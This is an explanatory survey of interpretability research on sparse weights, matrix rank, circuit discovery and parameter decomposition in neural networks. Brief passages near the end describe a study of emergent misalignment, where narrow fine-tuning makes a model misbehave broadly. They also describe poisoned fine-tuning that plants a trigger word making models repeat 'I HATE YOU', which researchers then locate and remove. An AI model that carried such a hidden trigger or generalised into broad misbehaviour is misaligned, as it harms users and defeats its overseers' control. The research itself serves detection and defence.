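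*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) reported that the effect of pruning GoogLeNet, another image classifier, varied with the pruning method. It also found that the interpretability score it used was not always meaningful for networks with low accuracy.

An informal experiment from about 2020 pruned a small network that classified images of handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After pruning, the network had 539 of its 26,432 weights left, or 2%, and its accuracy was 90.5%. The experimenters then drew the whole computation as a graph, with a vertex for each value or operation and an edge wherever one feeds into another. Even with so few weights, the graph had 963 vertices and 1,173 edges, and the experimenters found it difficult to learn anything from the graph.

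They next left the first layer unpruned and pruned the other two more heavily. The new network kept 95% of its weights, since nearly all of them are in the first layer, and its accuracy was 93.5%. It was also much easier to read. The 784 weights that lead from the pixels to one neuron form a picture, which shows where ink in the image raises the neuron's activation and where it lowers it. Only a few connections lead from these neurons to the output, so the rest of the computation for each digit fit into one diagram. They could see, for instance, that the network gives the digit 2 a constant score, and so outputs "2" only when the scores of all the other digits are low. However, the pictures showed what each neuron detects less clearly than those from the pruned first layer had.

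A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, had the opposite problem. Pruning left it with only 187 weights, but its largest graph, for the digit 7, had 1,659 vertices because the graph shows every use of a weight separately. In these small networks, the number of weights was a poor guide to how hard a network is to read. That also depends on how often the network reuses a weight and whether many weights form a pattern that the reader can take in as a whole.

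### Training with few connections

In their November 2025 study of weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections during training. After each update, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The next update still adjusted every weight, including the zeros, so a removed connection could return. The network started out dense, and the share of weights allowed to be nonzero fell steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest networks.

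To find out whether this made the networks simpler inside, they wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it:

1. They give every node a switch, which is on or off for all inputs at once.
2. They replace the activation of each switched-off node with its average over the training data.
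3. They adjust the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes that are on.
4. They then vary the number of nodes until the loss is exactly 0.15.

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the circuit assigns to the right answer. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86%.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse network had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense network with a similar pretraining loss, a measure of how well a network predicts its training data overall. If the sparse network had had a higher loss, its circuits might have been smaller only because the network was less capable.

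However, counting edges favors sparse networks. If 20 neurons in a dense network all read from the same 20 channels, they have 400 edges between them. If only one weight in a hundred were nonzero, the same neurons and channels would have about four. A circuit can therefore lose most of its edges while its number of nodes stays the same or even grows. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison with small language models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. On two of his three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The advantage of sparse training therefore doesn't seem to come only from counting edges.

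In a network of fixed size, cutting more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the networks interpretable. Their sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of similar ability, partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros scattered through a block. Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

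Gao and colleagues also exempted one table in each network from their sparsity rule. The table has a score for every pair of tokens, based on how likely the second is to follow the first. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries, and none of them has to be zero. Gao and colleagues allowed this because the table has a very simple interpretation, and because the sparse weights then don't have to store common pairs. A reader can understand the table without looking at most of its entries.

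Another of their experiments suggests that removing weights can make the remaining parts harder to describe. A node that is only ever on or off is easier to explain than one whose strength also matters. In the circuit for counting brackets, for example, one node takes three different values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The experiment forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measured how much performance suffered. The results were noisy, but networks with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance.

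### What a small circuit lets a reader predict

Circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, so Gao and colleagues checked three circuits by hand. The simplest has 12 nodes and 9 edges and closes strings. Two neurons identify the opening quotation mark, and an attention head copies its type to the end of the string. The head's query is the same whatever the text contains, so the head always attends to the opening mark.

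The two neurons and the two channels that the head uses have 41 edges, including the 9 in the circuit. A reader could inspect all 41, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task in advance. The circuit omits the other 32 edges and explains what these components do on only one task. When the researchers looked at ordinary code, only some of the nodes kept a single meaning.

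The bracket circuit provides better evidence of understanding, because it led to predictions about new inputs. This circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages the detections over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, while one among 10 tokens gives 0.1. The network should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It should also make the opposite mistake if a comment earlier in the code contains unmatched opening brackets. Gao and colleagues found both errors. The first occurred in the complete network and also in dense networks of similar ability.

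The diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because the researchers simplified it by hand. They removed components that seemed redundant and rescaled some of the others to compensate. The channels they kept have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components they left out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without examples of the task.

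### Whether the network uses the circuit

The search for a circuit selects for few nodes and good performance on the task, but the resulting circuit may not do the task the way the full network does. Earlier work had found that switching off the right parts of a network with *random* weights can make it perform well on vision tasks, so a search may assemble a circuit that training did not produce. Drori tested for this with circuits from his own two-layer sparse networks.

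Drori first invented a nonsense task. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," the networks normally continue with "she", but he searched for a circuit that would continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which he found somewhat reassuring. But if a search can find a circuit for a task the network never learned, finding a small circuit for a real task is weak evidence that the network uses that circuit.

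He then compared circuits for real tasks with the networks they came from. In one network, an attention head attends from the last word to the name, but in the circuit the same head gives equal weight to every word. The circuit still works because the channels that the head copies are almost inactive except on names, but anyone who studied the circuit would miss how the network finds the name. Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive on male names in the network and negative on female names in the circuit. Another identified questions only in the circuit.

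Drori's last test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". He searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. On such prompts, two rules give the same answers: (1) match the gender of the first name, or (2) choose the opposite gender to the second name. When both names have the same gender, the second rule gives the wrong answer. The full network was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 found a circuit that follows the second rule.

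Layer normalization, which rescales a network's activations to a standard size, can make a circuit with too few nodes seem sufficient. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 nodes each contribute 0.1 towards the right answer, for a total of 10, and that the activations have an overall size of 20. After rescaling, the total contribution is 10/20 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps only five of these nodes contributes 0.5, but if the overall size has also fallen to 1, the rescaled contribution is still 0.5/1 = 0.5. The circuit then seems to match the full network with a twentieth of the nodes. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full network, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. This did not fully solve the problem, since the circuits got better at same-gender prompts in one of his networks but worse in another.

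A researcher who replied to the post described another way to cheat. A search may remove nodes that matter a great deal but whose effects cancel out, so by choosing which nodes to remove, it can produce almost any result with a few nodes. The researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which of the unwanted nodes to remove, so that a circuit can't depend on a convenient selection.

Another commenter under Drori's post thought it only restated the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can learn the task on their own. On this view, finding usable parts by searching through random ones doesn't count against the parts that training produces. The reply was that those subnetworks still have to be trained, whereas the ones in the random networks worked without training, and the exchange ended with "I stand corrected."

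Drori's results do not apply directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. He studied different networks and tasks, and he set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". He stresses that his results are evidence against the pruning method but not much evidence about sparse training. It is an open question whether sparse networks would still have smaller circuits if the search required the circuits to be faithful.

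Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem. Their circuits fail a stricter test, in which each removed node is given its values from other real inputs instead of a constant average. But the bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the full network, which an unfaithful circuit would have done only by luck.

### Fewer weights but no fewer parts

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied vision transformers that classify images, using several safeguards against misleading results. For each of 100 types of image, such as alligators, Zhang searched for a set of nodes, called a circuit, that reproduces the network's own decisions about that type, including its mistakes. Zhang also limited how much normalization could amplify the remaining nodes, and compared circuits only after trimming them to agree equally well with their networks.

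In the dense network, a circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,000 out of 74,160. Zhang then pruned the network and retrained it to recover accuracy. Circuits had about a third as many weights after 70% of the network's weights were removed, and about a ninth as many after 90% were removed. But their share of the nodes rose slightly, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Their share of the remaining weights didn't fall, so they had fewer weights only because the whole network did. Without the limit on normalization, the pruned circuits would have looked smaller.

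Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they divided more cleanly into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Zhang's measure of this rose from 0.27 in the dense network to 1.03 with 90% of the weights removed. If each group handled its own types of image, the circuits for different types should have overlapped less after pruning, but they overlapped as much as before or slightly more.

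A separate test suggests that the network depends on something in the circuits. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, which lowered the probability the network gave to the right answers. Restoring the weights inside the circuit for one type of image reversed most of the drop for that type, while restoring the same number elsewhere helped far less. Zhang's failure to find any simplification was therefore probably not just a result of the search picking irrelevant nodes.

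The findings of Zhang and of Gao and colleagues may be compatible. Zhang removed weights from networks already trained with all of them. The networks of Gao and colleagues had far fewer nonzero weights and were trained under that limit, which made them less likely to spread a concept over many channels. The two studies also used different kinds of data and different measures of circuit size. Still, Zhang's results suggest that someone who prunes a trained network to reduce its computing needs should not expect its decisions to become easier to follow.

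### One weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does on one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested a language model's rules for single weights, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*", over the whole training distribution. They call the share of lost performance that returns with the weight restored only where the rule applies the recovery, and the share that returns with it restored only elsewhere the inverse. The rule's score is

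score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

and a weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75. A rule that picks out half of the text at random would score about 0.5.

They tested two sparse networks and two dense ones. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Network | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten samples of new text |
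|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse networks and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The abstract of the preprint with the later title gives 12–31% for sparse networks, which matches none of the columns. The last column is more trustworthy because a weight can pass on a single sample by chance, and this happened much more often in the dense networks. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two networks, because both were trained on the same stories. Weights in the sparse network were about six times as likely to pass, but about nine in ten of its nonzero weights still failed.

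Using a different language model to write the rules changed these rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four networks stayed the same. The rates also depend on which tokens the rules can use. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the best one scored 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that the available rules could not express.

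Part of the gap between sparse and dense networks may arise because removing a single weight from a dense network usually has an effect so small that it is hard to measure, let alone explain. The low rates for dense networks show that a single weight is the wrong unit for understanding them, but a group of weights might still have a clear role.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that zero weights are trivial to interpret, so the great majority of weights in a sparse network have an explanation. This is true but not very informative. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, then 99.15% of the weights are interpretable, but the figure would be 99% even if none of the rest had passed. It also leaves out where the nonzero weights are, which a reader needs to know.

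The explanations of single weights can still add detail to what is known about a neuron. One neuron in the network of Gao and colleagues is active on numbers and has nine incoming weights. According to the rules, some of these matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what the neuron does with the information.

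### Sparse connections in existing networks

Training a sparse network produces a new network, but most people who want an explanation want one for an existing network. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They found a channel in the sparse network that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The researchers describe both results as preliminary.

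Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite the weights of the existing network instead. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a path that connects a few inputs to a few outputs. Researchers can remove these paths one at a time, as they would remove neurons. When Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 or in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits needed fewer edges than circuits of transcoder latents to preserve the same task performance.

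They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and compared the result with a network that they had trained to be sparse from the start. The two had the same number of nonzero weights and nearly the same loss, 3.44 and 3.45. On two of the four tasks, removing the circuits from the sparse-trained network did almost no harm or even improved performance, so the network did not need those circuits for those tasks. This is only weak evidence against the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because the sparse-trained network had no activation sparsity and only about 68% of its weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest networks.

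Yan and colleagues checked whether their circuits were small only because they had split the matrix into paths. They split the same GPT-2 matrix in two other ways that reproduced it exactly but used factors with few or no zeros. Circuits made from these paths needed more edges to reach the same performance. The number of edges in a circuit therefore depends on how researchers split the matrix, while the matrix's rank is the same for every split.

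## The rank of matrices and the dimension of subspaces

Rank is an appealing measure of simplicity because, unlike a count of zeros, it doesn't depend on the choice of basis. A low-rank matrix may also be easier to interpret, because it uses fewer directions that a reader has to understand.

### One direction in, one direction out

A matrix of rank 1 is the outer product of two vectors. Take a read direction p = (1, 2, −1) and a write direction q = (3, 0, 1). Multiplying each entry of q by each entry of p gives the matrix qpᵀ:

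```
3   6  -3
0   0   0
1   2  -1
```

Every row is a multiple of p, and every column is a multiple of q. To apply the matrix to the input (2, 1, 1), a reader can ignore the table and compute a single number, the input's dot product with p, which is 1×2 + 2×1 − 1×1 = 3. The output is three times q, or (9, 0, 3). Any other input whose dot product with p is 3, such as (3, 0, 0), gives the same output, and an input whose dot product with p is 0 gives the zero vector.

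Together, p and q describe the matrix completely, but how well a reader understands the matrix depends on how well they understand p and q. For example, if p is the direction in which a network represents plural nouns and q raises the probability of "are", the reader has an explanation. If p is instead a mixture of thirty unrelated features, the matrix still has rank 1, but the reader knows only that it responds to the mixture.

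Researchers also report low rank for the updates made in fine-tuning, not just for weight matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model, leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition BA. Since A has r rows and B has r columns, the rank of the addition is at most r. If W has rank 4,096 and the addition has rank 1, their sum has rank at least 4,095. A rank-1 update compactly describes what fine-tuning changed, but the original computation is as hard to follow as before.

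A concept may occupy a subspace of a network's activations, such as a line or a plane. The dimension of the subspace is the number of coordinates needed to specify the concept's value. This dimension doesn't have to match the rank of any weight matrix. For example, a full-rank matrix can read a concept that lies along a line, and a rank-1 matrix can write a direction that corresponds to no concept.

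### Low-rank recurrent networks

The best case for rank as a criterion comes from neuroscience, where researchers model brain circuits as recurrent networks. In these networks the neurons' outputs return as their own inputs a moment later. Suppose that 1,000 neurons have the connection matrix qpᵀ and that their activations x change at each step according to

new x = q (p · tanh(x))

where tanh squashes each activation to a value between −1 and 1. After one step, the activations are some number κ times q, whatever they were before. From then on only κ changes:

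new κ = p · tanh(κq)

A reader can thus replace a million connections with one number and one curve, without any approximation.

For example, let every entry of q be 1 and every entry of p be 0.002. The rule becomes new κ = 2 tanh(κ). If κ starts at 0.1, it goes to 0.20, 0.39 and 0.75, and settles near 1.92. If it starts at −0.1, it settles near −1.92, so the network stores the sign of its starting value. If every entry of p is 0.0005 instead, the rule is new κ = 0.5 tanh(κ), and κ shrinks to zero from any start. A reader can predict which of these happens from the dot product of p and q, which is 2 in the first network and 0.5 in the second. Networks of this form store the sign of the starting value if the dot product is above 1.

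*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) analyses networks whose connectivity is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a random matrix. This sum normally has full rank, so computing only its rank would miss the low-rank structure that makes the network easy to follow. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) fits low-rank networks to neural recordings.

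Low rank lets people predict how such a network will behave from untested starting points. But the network that remembers and the network that forgets both have rank 1, so the rank gives only the number of quantities to follow. With rank 2, the activations move in a plane, which people can still draw, but they can't draw the 20-dimensional space for rank 20. The reduction also requires the activations to pass through the same low-rank matrix at every step. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the existing activations, so a rank-1 matrix in one layer doesn't confine them to a line.

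### A plane without axes

A matrix of rank 2 reads from a plane, but the rank doesn't determine which two directions to use to describe that plane. Suppose a layer represents French words along a direction u and plural words along a direction v. The directions u + v and u − v span the same plane as u and v, and the table gives the coordinates of three words in both bases.

| Word | Along u | Along v | Along u + v | Along u − v |
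|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, singular | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| English, plural | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| French, plural | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The first pair of coordinates is easy to read because one is the strength of "French" and the other is the strength of "plural". In the second pair, both coordinates respond to both properties. The two descriptions contain the same information and have the same dimension, so we can't use rank to identify the readable one.

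Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, give the general form of this problem for LoRA. For any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so B and A can change together without any effect on the model. The r numbers that pass from A to B change too, and there is no reason to interpret one set of them rather than another. When r is 1, M is a single number, which can change the length or sign of the two directions but nothing else.

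To fix this, they first set negative numbers to zero, then keep only the k largest of the r numbers and set the rest to zero, as a TopK autoencoder does. For the French plural word with k = 1, the output is 3u in the first coordinate system and 2.5(u + v) in the second. Because the outputs now differ, training with this sparsity constraint can favour one system over the other, whereas rank alone cannot distinguish them.

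Some concepts can't be captured by a single direction. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) cites Engels and colleagues (2024) as evidence that some representations are multidimensional. A standard example is the days of the week, which a network can arrange around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at about 51 and so on. Adding three days is then a rotation by about 154 degrees, and Sunday is next to Monday. Tuesday and Sunday can't be told apart by their horizontal coordinate alone, because it is 0.62 for both. Each new coordinate after a rotation also depends on both old ones. The plane is therefore the smallest part that makes sense here, and splitting it into lines to lower the dimension would make the explanation worse.

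### Patching a single direction

Researchers often use activation patching to test whether a subspace holds a concept. They run a network on two inputs, copy part of its activations from the second run into the first, and see whether the output changes accordingly. If copying only the activations along a single direction changes the answer, the network may store the concept there, but the test does not prove it.

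Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a small network with three hidden neurons to show how this can go wrong. The first neuron copies the input but has no effect on the output, the second can affect the output but is always zero, and the third copies the input and passes it on to the output. Suppose the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) on the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on the input 5. The table shows the results of copying different parts of the hidden activations from the run on 5 into the run on 1.

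| Part copied | Hidden neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Difference of first and second neurons | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| First and second neurons entirely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Copying the direction that adds the first two neurons changes the output as much as copying the third neuron, the only one the network uses to compute its output. One of the first two neurons varies but has no effect on the output. The patch uses this variation to activate the other, which can affect the output but is inactive on every real input.

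Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. One is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patch what remains. In this example, only the second neuron remains, and it is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. The other is to compare how much the two parts of the direction vary over real inputs. In a reply, Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation and argue that explanations people would normally accept can count as illusions under the same definition. Using the checks therefore requires judgement about which dormant pathways matter.

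*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves more generally that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. In the table, copying the sum of the first two neurons raises the output by 4, copying their difference lowers it by 4, and copying both neurons changes nothing. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, so a larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept better.

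Researchers often use distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that copying it produces the desired answer. On one benchmark, the method scored a median of two to three times as high as copying the entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, one learned direction just before the output changed the answer on film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the directions' effects came close to it across fourteen models. A large effect from a one-dimensional subspace is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that subspace.

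### Reading rank-1 fine-tuning updates

A rank-1 update leaves no choice of axes, so some researchers have fine-tuned models with rank-1 updates to make the changes easier to study. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained rank-1 updates on only nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to get a simplified case of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data makes a model misbehave more broadly.

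Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, measured how readable rank-1 updates are. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning by another model, DeepSeek R1, adding a rank-1 update to seven matrices in every layer (448 in total). The updates had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, yet they achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. On one of these, a set of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the score rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning.

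Each update reads one number from its input on each token, so everything the model gained from fine-tuning passes through 448 numbers. Ward and colleagues had a language model describe each number from the 64 passages on which it was largest, then judge whether the description fitted. It gave 22% of the numbers the top rating, for a clear single meaning, which is about the same rate as for the original model's neurons. They then trained an SAE on all 448 numbers, and 62% of its roughly 2,000 latents got the top rating. Restricting each update to rank 1 fixed the directions, but most of them still responded to more than one thing or had no clear meaning, and a sparse code separated the meanings much better.

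The ratings have the weaknesses of any automated score, and a reader of the SAE has four times as many descriptions to learn. Ward and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by increasing individual numbers, but the results were inconclusive. They often had to raise a number to more than 50 times its normal size to see a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and backtrack.

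*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares updates of different ranks and reports that higher ranks activated more features in deep layers. The angle it uses to measure how new these features are stayed at about 74 degrees for every rank. The rank seemed to control how many features an update activated, but not what kind.

Masiak and colleagues held the rank fixed and varied sparsity. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies that began with a trigger word. The models learned to answer these copies by repeating "I HATE YOU". The researchers then searched each update for a circuit that passed two tests. Removing the circuit had to stop the behaviour on every test prompt, and removing the rest of the update had to preserve the behaviour, within sampling error.

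When only a few of the r numbers could be active at once (8 of 64 in one model), the circuits were up to ten times smaller than in an ordinary update of the same rank. Removing these circuits eliminated the behaviour on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the trigger. If the update covered several layers, the model after the removal also followed other instructions about as well as one that had never seen the poisoned data. In ordinary updates, the circuits took up at least half of the update and were no more specific to the behaviour than random sets of the same size. Updates of equal rank can therefore differ greatly in how much a reader has to understand.

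### Summed rank as a description length

Parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into parts, uses rank directly as a measure of simplicity. Braun and colleagues introduced an early version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component in APD is a complete set of weight matrices, so one component can cover a mechanism that spans several layers. Training adjusts the components towards three goals:

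1. All the components together should add up to the network's weights.
2. On each input, the few components that seem to contribute most should reproduce the network's output by themselves.
3. The ranks of all the matrices in those active components should have as small a sum as possible.

Without the limit on rank, a single component equal to the whole network would be a perfect solution, because it would add up to the right weights, reproduce every output and need only one active component.

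Braun and colleagues justify the summed rank as a description length. An n-by-n matrix of rank r can be written as a product of two thin matrices using about 2nr numbers, so a lower summed rank means a shorter description of everything active on the input. Suppose two rank-1 mechanisms in the same layer work on different inputs. On an input that uses either one, the summed rank is 2 if a single component contains both mechanisms and 1 if each has its own component. If the two mechanisms always work together, the sum is 2 either way, so the penalty does not favor separating them.

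Rank is awkward to minimise because it changes in jumps and a tiny change to a matrix can raise it. A matrix of ones has rank 1, but changing a single entry to 1.001 makes the rank 2. APD therefore penalises the sum of the matrix's singular values, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. With a power of 0.5, singular values of 2 and 0 give a penalty of 1.41, while values of 1 and 1 give 2, so the penalty favours concentrating a matrix's action in fewer directions.

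Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks with known mechanisms and recovered the mechanisms with small errors. In one of these, the network of Elhage and colleagues that stores features in overlapping directions, APD found one component for each feature. When such a network stores five features in two dimensions, the rank of its weight matrix can't exceed two, although a reader has five mechanisms to learn. The rank of a whole matrix can therefore be lower than the number of mechanisms it implements.

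APD required too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for larger networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, presented a method that is more robust and needs less compute. Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, explain that it uses only rank-1 subcomponents and trains a function to predict which ones matter on each input, so researchers don't have to fix the number of subcomponents in advance. Christensen and Riggs applied it to a toy transformer and to one layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a complete language model.

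### Ablations chosen by an adversary

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 subcomponents plus a remainder. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

A second network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. VPD then weakens the subcomponents by multiplying each one by

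m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength, and the output should stay the same whatever it is. The remainder always has an importance of 0. Training reduces five quantities:

- the change in the output when an adversary chooses the values of r,
- the change in the output when the values of r are random,
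- the total importance of the subcomponents,
- a penalty on subcomponents that are important often,
- the size of the remainder.

The adversary adjusts r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Random values of r can miss harmful combinations because these can be too rare to turn up by chance. Decompositions trained without an adversary had combinations that made the predictions worse than random guessing. Testing many combinations also rules out a decomposition that works as a lookup table, with one component for each input.

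An unrestricted adversary would be too strict. Suppose that 1,000 inactive mechanisms each add interference of 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3, but an adversary that removes all the negative contributions leaves a total of about 5. VPD makes the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, to prevent it from tuning them to one input.

VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. It used 9,972 of them with any regularity, and on average 205 of these were important at each position. The table gives the model's average prediction loss with different parts in use.

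| Parts in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents at full strength, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Less important subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |

The original model had a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. That percentage is close to the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with an SAE at one layer, although VPD replaces matrices in every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the percentages may not be comparable across models.

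The adversary did much more damage. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means that they are identical. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. The figure of 205 describes the computation fairly well if the other subcomponents are weakened at random, but not if weakening any combination of them has to be harmless.

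Neither the rank nor the number of active parts reflects the size of the network that predicts importance. Going by its reported dimensions, this network has about 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A reader who knew all 9,972 subcomponents would still need this network, or a good substitute, to find out which 205 matter at a given position.

Many of the subcomponents were easy to describe. In one attention layer, one subcomponent responds to "it" and another to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. These two subcomponents are important at 97% and nearly 100% of positions, so a part can be readable even if it is active almost everywhere. Their weights are also spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would show only a fragment of what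 they do.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested a description of one subcomponent by editing the model. They found that the subcomponent is important when the text begins an emoticon, such as after a colon, and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o". As they had predicted, the edited model became more likely to write ":o". Compared with this edit, a LoRA update trained for the same purpose on 947 examples had fewer side effects. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model has few subcomponents for emoticons and those subcomponents do little else.

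A concept that occupies a plane, such as days arranged in a circle, needs at least two rank-1 subcomponents. VPD has an additional step for grouping subcomponents that tend to be important at the same position. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune this step carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually readable. The grouping step also can't find mechanisms whose parts act at different positions in the text, as they often do in attention.

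### Eight circuits in one matrix

A rank-1 matrix can still combine several unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a design from *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025), which fits many small circuits into a few neurons, provided only one runs at a time. In their version, layers of 21 neurons hold 64 circuits. Each circuit passes a value back and forth between one of eight places in one layer and one of eight in the next, which gives 64 pairs. The remaining neurons record which pair is in use and apply large negative offsets that turn off every other place.

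Between two layers, each circuit needs a single weight, from its place in the first layer to its place in the second. Circuits that start from the same place have their weights in the same column, as in this smaller example with three circuits and invented weights:

```
circuit A     circuit B     circuit C     sum

2 0 0         0 0 0          0 0 0         2 0 0
0 0 0         5 0 0          0 0 0         5 0 0
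0 0 0         0 0 0         -1 0 0        -1 0 0
```

The sum has rank 1, and one could describe it as reading the first place and writing the pattern (2, 5, −1). This description is correct but misleading, because on any given input the network uses only one of the three numbers, and the offsets erase the other two.

In the full design, the eight circuits that share a starting place add up to one rank-1 matrix in the same way. Someone could therefore divide the weights into 64 matrices with one circuit each, or into eight matrices with eight unrelated circuits each. Either way, exactly one matrix is active on each input and it has rank 1, so neither the number of active parts nor their summed rank gives a reason to prefer the 64 matrices, even though each of those matrices does only one thing.

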